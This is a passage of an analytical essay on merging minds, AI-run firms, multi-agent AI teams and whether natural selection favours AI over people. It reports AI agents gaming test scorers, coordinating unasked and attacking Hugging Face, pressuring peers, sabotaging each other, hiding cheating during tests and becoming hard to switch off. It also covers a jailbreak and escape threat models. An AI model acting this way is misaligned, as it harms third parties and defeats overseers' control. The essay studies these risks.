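Emulations in a clan remain separate people, though they have a lot in common. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider what would happen if minds joined instead. An economist linked to a physicist could notice a connection between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Members of a group often do less than they could and hope the others will make up for it, but merged minds could make their individual and collective desires the same and check each other's commitment directly.

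The two halves of the human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut these fibres, each half seems to have its own knowledge and attention, though researchers still dispute whether that makes two minds. Sotala and Valpola suggest that joining two brains would be like reversing this operation, and estimate that it would take at least millions of connections. In 2006 an implant with 96 electrodes let a person control a robotic hand by thought. Later implants have had over a thousand electrodes, still far too few to join two brains by this estimate.

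The paper calls the remaining problem "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques". Hinton's account of mortal computation suggests that it is harder. No two brains encode knowledge in the same way, so more electrodes alone would not make one person's memories readable to another. Sotala and Valpola's answer is an exocortex, an artificial extension that the brain would gradually learn to use and that could then connect to other people's exocortices. They cite experiments in which a device turned images into touch patterns on the tongue, and people began to experience the patterns as sight. The cortex can therefore make sense of unfamiliar signals, but reading another person's memories would be a much bigger step.

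Selection might not favour merging even if it worked. A merger turns two minds into one, which halves their number. Merged minds would become more common only if they were productive enough to pay for the copies needed to make up that loss. Digital minds could avoid some of the loss by merging copies of themselves and letting the originals carry on separately.

### Firms that can have offspring

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel asks what would happen if every worker and manager in a company were an AI system that can do almost anything a person can. Patel, a technology podcaster, wrote the essay with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and is only "25% sure" that it is roughly right.

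In Patel's example, an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out smaller, specialised copies and absorb what they learned. The company could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Good engineers would no longer be scarce, and the main expense would be computing time for the most important decisions.

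For the theory of selection, the biggest change would be in how firms reproduce. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves until all firms descend from one, and answers that corporations are made of people. Even the AI-run firms Rainey describes would have to hire new people each time somebody copied their software. The firms Patel describes could copy their staff too, so every part of a new firm would descend from its parent.

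Patel still doubts that one firm would take over the economy. Easier coordination would let firms grow much larger, but their internal planning needs an outside test of success, which profits and losses now provide. A giant firm with no competitors could keep getting better at something nobody wants. Shareholders would also struggle to control managers who knew vastly more than they did.

Patel predicts almost perfect communication inside the firm, but specialisation would make this harder. Averaging weights works for identical copies, but a small model trained to run data centres and another trained to negotiate contracts no longer have matching weights to average. Patel suggests other methods, such as written summaries or direct edits to the central model, but these require the central model to identify what is worth keeping. He also says AI systems might do better to keep communicating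 in words or similar symbols, because having to compress a thought can improve it. If so, some of the limits of human speech may be useful.

### When copies disagree

Copies are identical only at the moment of copying. If one spends a year negotiating with customers and another spends it guarding a data centre, they will end up with different habits and loyalties. Resetting them to a saved state prevents this but also erases what they learned. Hanson makes a related point about specialists, whose adaptations may be impossible to combine in a single mind. A group of copies that learns and specialises therefore has to accept some disagreement among its members.

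Copies can come into conflict even if they have identical values. Suppose two copies each want above all to stay alive, but the only available chip can run just one of them. Each wants its own survival, so they compete for the chip. A reader of Overcoming Bias made the same point in reply to Hanson: emulations who all put the individual first would gain little from being alike. The cloned cells of a body avoid this conflict, but a copied mind acts on what it wants, and it may not want its copies to survive in its place.

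Shulman's partial answer is that an emulation about to make two copies, if it cares equally about both, has a reason to train each to care about the other. The training might work, but the copies would have to keep caring about each other even if they had only one chip between them.

Similar copies can also fail together. Suppose a bank employs 1,000 guards and a fraudster has a trick that fools any one guard 1% of the time. If the guards react independently, the trick will fool about ten of them, and the chance that it fools all 1,000 is almost zero. If the guards are identical copies in identical situations, the average number fooled is the same, but there is a 1% chance that the trick fools every one. This matters for selection because a lineage can outgrow its rivals for years and then disappear after a single attack or software fault. Keeping several different lineages would reduce the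 danger but sacrifice some of the easy coordination that copying offered.

### Chips, power and factories

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700 watts, and a large model may need several, though they can serve many users at once. Hinton acknowledges that digital immortality requires high energy use and precise manufacturing. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 700 watts costs $1.68 a day, and the chip costs far more than the electricity it uses over its working life. A brain also needs a body, which must be fed, and about two decades of upbringing before it can do most skilled jobs.

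Brains have a clearer advantage in upkeep. They replace worn-out molecules and can often work around minor damage. People can also raise children with food and care, without a factory. Chips can't repair or reproduce themselves. The most advanced ones come from a few factories, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. People run these factories, the mines that provide their materials and the power stations that supply electricity to data centres.

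Software can therefore multiply quickly only while there are spare chips. Once every chip is busy, a new copy has to replace an old one or wait for people to build more hardware. Competition for chips could select strongly among digital minds and still leave them dependent on people. The need for hardware also weakens Shulman's war example, because a superorganism whose chip factories were destroyed might have perfect backups but nothing to run them on. Digital minds would no longer depend on people if machines could run the whole supply chain, including the mines and factories.

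### The substrate or the organisation?

Arguments for digital minds often combine the advantages of hardware with those of good organisation. One way to separate them is to ask whether a single AI model working alone would have a given advantage, and whether people could get it by organising themselves well.

| Advantage | Would a single AI model have it? | Could a group of people get it? |
|---|---|---|
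| Faster thinking | Yes, on fast enough hardware | Only for work they can divide |
| Backup | Yes, if somebody stores the weights | Partly, by writing things down |
| Editing and testing on copies | Yes, if somebody knows what to change | No |
| Expansion | Yes, with more chips | By recruiting more members |
| Pooling experience by averaging weights | No, it needs copies | No |
| Division of labour | No | Yes |
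| Independent checks on mistakes | No | Yes |
| Shared aims | Not applicable | Partly, through pay, rules and loyalty |

Speed, backup, editing and expansion come mainly from digital hardware, while division of labour and independent checks come mainly from organisation. Averaging weights needs both, because somebody has to give the copies different things to learn and then combine the results. Shulman's fourfold gain also needs both, because digital hardware allows a mind to be saved at its best, and loyalty or a contract makes the copies accept deletion.

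Whether a mind's substrate is digital matters more than whether it is silicon. Hinton's low-power analog machines would be artificial, but their knowledge would be tied to one body, as ours is. An emulated person would arguably still be human but would have most of the advantages of an AI model.

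## Do groups of AI systems outperform single ones?

Developers already run AI models in teams, so researchers can measure what organisation adds when the model stays the same. Each member of a team is an agent, a language model that chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. It keeps track of the task through its context, the text of its instructions and of what it has read and done so far. Two agents often have identical weights and differ only in their contexts.

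### Voters, workers and peers

In the simplest team, each agent tries the whole task alone, and a fixed rule, usually a majority vote, picks the answer. The agents don't communicate, so no messages can be lost, but an agent that finds something useful can't tell the others. Each extra attempt also takes about as much computation as the first. Voting works only when agents can give identical answers, as they can on a multiple-choice test but not in an essay.

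In a system with a coordinator and workers, one agent splits the job into parts, hands them out and combines the results. The workers can investigate different things at the same time, and the coordinator may catch their mistakes. But vague instructions can waste the workers' effort. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a coordinator that asked its workers to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

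In a peer group, agents exchange messages and none is in charge. In a typical "debate", every agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, often for several rounds. A good objection can correct a mistake, but a mistake stated confidently can also spread. The reading grows quickly with the number of agents, from 20 messages per round for five agents (four each) to 90 for ten. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) ran three-round debates among five agents. Each debate used about 19,600 tokens (pieces of words), as many as 22 separate answers to the same question would use.

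### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, including a hybrid in which workers report to a coordinator and also talk to each other. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps, so the members of a team had to split the steps available to a single agent.

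| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

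The changes are relative, so the +81% means success rose from 35% to 63%. Averaged over all tasks and team types, the change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a company while another goes through its official filings and a third looks at its operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks are harder to share. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up steps that the team needed for thinking.

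Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This result held up best under the study's stricter statistical checks. It suggests that teams will become less useful for today's tasks as models improve, though people may then give the models harder tasks.

The study has some weaknesses. The two programming sets had only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. The independent teams had 37% success overall, against 47% for single agents, but the system joined their outputs together instead of having them vote, which gives up the main advantage of independent attempts. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

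### Was the budget equal?

Results from Anthropic's research tool seem more favourable to groups. A team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

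But by Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On a benchmark of hard-to-find web facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure therefore combines the benefit of teamwork with the benefit of using more tokens. Anthropic argues that one agent can't always make use of more tokens, because its context fills up and it can search only so many places one after another. That is plausible for very broad searches. The company advises against teams for work with many dependencies between its parts, which it says includes most programming.

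A fairer test lets the single model use more computation too, for instance by answering several times and taking a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, models got 67.0% of questions right in a single attempt and 71.5% after a debate among five agents. A vote on the five agents' initial answers would have scored 74.7%, so the debate made the group less accurate.

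Across the nine studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 of the comparisons that also allowed a check against repeated attempts. In 53 of those 123, the advantage disappeared when teams were compared with repeated attempts. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so we can't infer from these proportions how often teams fail in general.

Other comparisons from 2026 found similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that, across three families of models, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts when both had the same number of thinking tokens. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of team with a single agent on ten benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the model throughout. Debate scored 9.67 percentage points higher than the single agent on a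 programming test but 1.96 points lower overall, and used 1.39 times as many tokens.

The one exception in the audit is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). On a difficult multiple-choice exam, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, voting scored 68.7%, debate scored 70.0%, and a "mixture of agents", in which several models answer and others read and combine their answers, scored 71.4%. The gains are small, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the study compared the methods at roughly similar levels of computation but did not match them question by question.

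In theory, debate should help little when every agent has read the same question, because the agents' messages can't contain any information about the answer that wasn't already in the question or the models. Debate may still help, because a model rarely gets everything it could out of a question on the first try, but thinking for longer or trying again may help too.

### Crowded contexts and bad handoffs

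The theoretical case for single agents may not hold when a task is too long for one context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that the proofs behind it assume that an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context fills. If it does fall, a fresh agent has an advantage, but the old agent has to tell it what matters, and some information may be lost.

Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must go right. An agent with a clear context gets each step right 99.9% of the time, but after 50 steps its context is crowded and its accuracy falls to 99%. It completes the job about 58% of the time. If it hands over to a fresh agent halfway, and the handover note omits something vital one time in ten, the pair succeeds about 81% of the time. If the note omits something vital half the time, the pair succeeds only 45% of the time. So a relay of agents can outperform a single agent on a sequential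 task if the task is long enough and the notes are good. The same article describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by breaking it into single steps.

In practice, a lot goes wrong when agents work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the study found 14 kinds of failure. About 42% of failures came from the set-up, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37% came from agents misunderstanding each other or not passing on information. The rest came from poor checking of the final result. Rewording the prompts was not enough to fix these problems.

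In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked at 3,211 failed discussions between agents. The agents more often failed because they agreed too early or dropped a correct minority answer than because they made mistakes in the first round. Many of the errors appeared just after the agents first saw each other's replies. The study looked only at failures, so it can't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer.

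Discussion ought to be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this in people with "hidden profile" problems, where the facts everyone has favour a wrong choice and the facts only individuals have favour the right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi set such problems for five agents running a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. A single agent given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time, but the group was right only 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing among the four options. Agents that received irrelevant messages from other problems did better, at 24.8%, apparently because those messages pushed them less towards the wrong answer.

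Groups of more capable models make better decisions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options and then chose between them. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running its other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so it is better to put all the facts in one context if they fit. When they don't fit, or when privacy rules keep them apart, a group may be the only option.

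### Larger teams

Two studies suggest that the best team size is modest. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that one of Google's weaker models did best with seven. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building software applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents, though this measures efficiency rather than the quality of the software.

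Anthropic tested a much larger group, setting 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, with a shared forum for discussion. Running Mythos Preview, an earlier model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately, each on a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were in places where nobody had told the separate agents to look. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both found more than using either alone.

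Those agents didn't need each other's work. In another of Anthropic's tests, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together, and all the games were bad. Agents on older models kept making conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Agents on some newer models avoided conflict by hardly touching each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5, the most recent model in that test, both shared their work and got most of it accepted. Coordination has improved with newer models, so the 2025 results may understate what today's teams can do. However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own products.

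### Copies make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have much the same blind spots, so they lack the independent errors that the jury theorem requires. If *n* agents each estimate a number, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are worth 1.8 independent agents, and a million copies are worth barely 2. The formula is only a rough guide to votes, but the same ceiling explains why adding copies soon stops helping.

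Models from different companies may also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity. In its main example, models asked for a metaphor about time nearly all produced one of two ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find that the answers formed two clusters. They also objected that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would make almost any set of answers look alike. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt made answers more varied. It is still unsettled whether the effect is serious.

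The evidence is clearer for copies of a single model. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents on a project at once, 18 of them gave their first piece of work the same name. In a test where agents had to share a limited computer system, they all tried to get ahead by sending requests more often. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

Mixing different models can make their errors overlap less, but a weaker model also adds more errors. So far, mixing has helped less than one might hope. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different developers. Their errors overlapped less, but the vote improved by only 0.3 percentage points. In a small set of tests by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

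Similarity does not guarantee cooperation either. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. These instructions were enough to make the copies take each other for saboteurs and begin sabotaging in return. With Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs, but with two older models it mostly ended by force or not at all.

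### Debates inside one model

Recent reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that this text often works like a conversation between several points of view. In its experiments, models were rewarded only for correct answers, but their reasoning became more conversational during training. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

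Dialogue therefore seems to be a useful way to reason even for one model. This may partly explain why debate between separate agents adds so little, since the single agent in a comparison may already be simulating a debate. The simulated participants also have an advantage over a team because they all share the same context, so nothing has to be summarised for the others. But they also share one set of weights and probably the same blind spots.

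Minds also become harder to count. Five copies of a model in a debate are one mind if we count sets of weights, but five if we count contexts. A model that argues with itself in a single context is one mind by either count. We can't tell from either count whether the voices are minds in any deeper sense, since one novelist can write a good argument between two characters.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

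In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential material.

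Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents developed an organisation that nobody had designed for them. One agent became the main coordinator and for a time sent about a tenth of all the assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the result "a sprawling hierarchy". The agents agreed on signals for claiming work or vetoing a risky step. They also duplicated each other's work and sometimes openly clashed.

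Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, so that the others could learn from the results. This looks like the self-sacrifice Shulman expects of superorganisms, but recruiters had to talk agents into it, sometimes with heavy pressure. The recruiters often approached agents with little computing budget left.

It is unclear whether the group outperformed a single agent. METR thinks the group reached some intermediate goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Nobody has tested one agent with the combined budget of 1,200 agents. The group also spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test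 didn't include. The agents had inferred the check from a published paper about the test, and they did not correct the mistake in more than 70,000 messages and files.

A hive mind would share thoughts or goals so closely that it acted as one. These agents knew one another only through what they wrote down, and they had to ask, persuade and sometimes overrule one another. Of 533 agents already in contact well before the attack, over 90% soon joined it, but some did not. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. A simpler explanation for the agents' common purpose is that agents with nearly the same weights, similar impossible tasks and the same messages to read would often settle on the same plan, even if each cared mostly about passing its own test.

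## Does natural selection favour AI systems over people?

If AI systems vary and some kinds leave more copies than others, those kinds will become common, regardless of what, if anything, they want. This argument from natural selection is about populations, whereas many warnings about AI start from how a single, very intelligent machine would reason. Such a machine might gather power and resist shutdown, even if nobody had designed it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

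Butler made an early version of the argument from selection in "Darwin Among the Machines", which he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He wrote, in a line that Boudry and Friederich quote, that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat us well, because they would need us to feed and repair them, and he admitted that they couldn't yet breed without our help. Even so, he urged his readers to destroy every machine.

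Critics still emphasize that admission. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay objects that computers would first have to copy themselves without human help and keep getting better at it. In 1991 the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted something close to this in *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*. They expected that within 50 to 100 years people would create organisms that reproduced and evolved into something different from what their designers had made.

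### Hendrycks's four premises

The fullest version of the argument comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a case that rests on four premises:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection.
2. Competition among firms and among armies makes this selection strong enough to weaken safety measures.
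3. Selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. The mechanisms that make people and animals cooperate will not protect people from AI systems far more capable than they are.

If all four are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people may lose control of their future. "Selfish" here is a technical term for a system that behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. AI systems that help each other but not people also count as selfish.

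Hendrycks illustrates the process with a company whose AI produces advertisements. At first the staff give it detailed instructions and check the results. After a year without problems, they only ask it for a new campaign, and eventually they may give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rival companies do the same, because an AI that waits for approval is slower. Some companies tell their AI not to break the law, while others tell it only to avoid getting caught. An AI with the looser instruction has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it.

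### How Darwinian is AI development?

The first premise is the least controversial. Developers release many models, build most of them on earlier ones, and drop those that sell badly. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses the data and designs of its predecessors, which Hendrycks counts as inheritance. But most products in a competitive market also meet these conditions for natural selection.

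Boudry and Friederich therefore ask *how* Darwinian the process is. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" scheme, which ranks evolving populations on several scales, such as how faithfully members copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they multiply but have no source of new variants. Comparing AI models with bacteria shows where the largest differences lie.

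| Scale | Bacteria evolving in an antibiotic | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mostly random mutation | Mostly changes that engineers choose, then training |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Often large, including whole new designs |
| Inheritance | From the parent cell, with some genes from other bacteria | From earlier models, rival firms and published research |
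| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, buyers, users and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think these differences make predictions from biology unreliable. Their case depends mainly on the last row, because selectors with foresight can see where a line of development is heading and change course. Borrowing between firms matters less. It makes a family tree of models hard to draw, but it wouldn't stop a harmful trait from spreading and might help it spread.

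The two philosophers even expect blind selection to matter less as intelligence increases, because a superintelligent AI would design its successors. This may well be true of a single AI. But if many AIs compete, each could plan carefully and still not control which of them prevails.

### Does competition make AI less safe?

Hendrycks supports the second premise with the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned or predicted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step, developers gave up some understanding and control in return for better performance.

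Boudry and Friederich reply that competition favours whatever buyers and regulators reward, which can include safety, and that it has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much less dangerous because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and courts award damages. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that rival suppliers would neglect safety.

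They also admit that AI differs from both industries. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in countless ways, and nobody understands a large neural network as well as engineers understand a reactor. Another difference is that a passenger who chooses a careless airline risks her own life, whereas a firm that buys a ruthless AI agent may profit while other people bear the harm, as they do with pollution.

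Suppose an AI agent can earn its owner $10,000 by breaking a rule, and regulators catch 5% of offenders. If the fine is $100,000, the average penalty is $5,000, so agents that break the rule earn more and firms buy more of them. If the fine is $300,000, the average penalty is $15,000, and breaking the rule loses money. But an agent that weighs the fine against the profit will then obey the rule and earn as much as one that always obeys. For agents that always obey to become more common than those that weigh the fine, buyers or regulators would have to detect which agents are willing to break the rule, as well as which ones have broken it.

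Some evidence suggests that the market rewards good behaviour. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that models have been scoring better on tests of alignment, which check whether an AI behaves as people want. Rinehart says competition to release new models has given firms a reason to build better alignment tools. His evidence counts against the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it is weaker evidence about a calculating agent, because such an agent would also do well on the tests.

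### Lions, spaniels and language models

Natural selection often favours behaviour that we would call ruthless. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon disappear. Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to have a similar result, without any violence. An AI system that is easy to switch off will probably not last as long as one that a company relies on so heavily in its daily work that switching it off would cause chaos. This holds whether or not either system has a goal of surviving.

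Boudry and Friederich object that the definition of selection changes partway through the argument. The broad definition, which covers both lions and dogs, is enough to show that selection acts on AI, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from lions and other wild animals. In their view, AI is more like a dog, because developers control which systems get copied and have good reasons to get rid of those that lie or disobey. We could still call a spaniel's genes "selfish" because they get breeders to copy them by giving the dog floppy ears, but that wouldn't help us judge whether spaniels are dangerous.

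Hendrycks anticipated some of this in an appendix, where he argues that artificial selection can't easily cancel out natural selection. An AI that detects a test can hide the traits people want to remove. A developer who breeds gentler agents may lose customers to one who doesn't. Once a company depends on an agent, it may be too late to withdraw it.

On the first point, Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so hiding can't explain where selfishness comes from. That is correct, but a bad trait can also begin by accident. Hendrycks describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It could score more by circling the same three targets than by finishing the race, so it kept circling, even while crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire.

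Once some AI models have a bad trait, testing can favour those that hide it. Suppose a developer tests 100 candidate models, ten of which cheat, and two of those ten behave well whenever they recognise a test. The test removes the other eight. Cheats fall from 10% of the models to about 2%, but the two that remain are the ones that hide their cheating during tests. The example supports both sides, because selection by people has made the models safer on average but has also favoured concealment.

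In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that present language models have no selfish aims to conceal. An animal must constantly maintain and rebuild its body or die, and natural selection has given it drives that help it do so. Thirst makes it travel far to find water, and a dislike of bitter berries makes it spit them out before they can poison it. A language model produces its output for others and takes its goals from their prompts. It has no drive of its own to survive, dominate or compete for resources, and it has absorbed human values along with human language.

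This is a good reason not to assume that a chatbot secretly wants power. It is a weaker objection to Hendrycks's argument, which doesn't require AI systems to want anything. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees with Heylighen about present models, but adds that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone. A system can also do harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they were trying to pass tests set by OpenAI.

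### Would AI have a reason to cooperate?

Selection has also produced much cooperation, so Hendrycks needs the fourth premise to explain why AI would not cooperate with us. He goes through the usual causes of cooperation. Vampire bats give blood to hungry companions, who may later return the favour, but this works only while both sides have something to offer, and he thinks people would have little to offer a far more capable AI. Animals also help their relatives, but we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (The paper states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round here, but the point doesn't depend on it.) Groups whose members cooperate can beat other groups, but a group made up only of AI systems would probably beat one that included slower human members.

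Hendrycks argues that three things must be true for a wiser AI to also be kinder, as some people hope: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and an AI that knows them will act on them. An AI trying to create as much pleasure as possible, for example, might conclude that machines could produce more of it than humans could with the same energy.

These points are mostly persuasive about an AI that has no obligations to people and that people haven't selected for obedience. They apply less well if people have selected it for obedience. A sheepdog obeys a shepherd who is not its relative because shepherds have long bred from the dogs that obeyed. The fourth premise therefore matters mainly if people have already lost control over which AI systems get copied. Hendrycks does consider deliberate controls, but as remedies that people would have to apply.

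The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar objection in his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. He argued that people will "reproduce and recommend" the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and that most of us don't look for ruthless assistants. Economists also have models of how people can get good work from an agent that doesn't share their interests, for example by tying its reward to results. Cowen found little of either idea in the paper. Since Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, Cowen asked why the paper relied on verbal arguments instead of a formal model.

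The request was reasonable, because the premises describe forces that pull in different directions and we can't tell from words alone which is stronger. But Cowen's first assumption is less reassuring than it looks, because a system can please people without serving them. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by only appearing useful, and that people who train an AI to say what they believe is true may teach it to flatter them.

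### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels. Szathmáry had helped to define the major transitions in evolution. The paper distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment, and success is whatever leads to more copies.

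Developers already act as breeders when they generate many versions of a prompt or model, test them all and keep the best. Tierra was an early digital ecosystem in which small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs, and others then evolved to exploit the parasites. The programs were harmless because they could not leave the experiment.

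Müller and colleagues think commercial AI may soon reach this stage, though they don't claim it has yet, and they don't trust breeding to prevent it. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people have kept control of other species mainly by being cleverer than them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape. An escaped system needn't be cleverer than its victims to manipulate them, since the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

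The features that Boudry and Friederich consider un-Darwinian could also help AI systems adapt. AI systems could inherit improvements that their predecessors had learned, and could improve by design without waiting for lucky mutations. In an article that Stuff republished, Rob Brooks describes how a language model might predict which functions it needed to survive and copy itself, then find and add the code, much as bacteria pick up useful genes from one another. The foresight in that process would come from the AI itself.

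Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", and at greater length in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and on his blog. One dispute concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites programs that write code and the system keeps the promising versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that whether a version produces offspring depends mostly on passing programming tests that people chose, so the process is still a form of breeding.

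He also denies that greater ability brings a desire to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and no grandmaster can now beat them, yet they are no harder to control than before. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings ambition. Müller and colleagues worry instead that a more capable AI will be harder to stop if something goes wrong. A chess program can't deceive its owner because it has no information about people, but an agent that can write persuasive emails and break into computers has skills that could make it harder to control.

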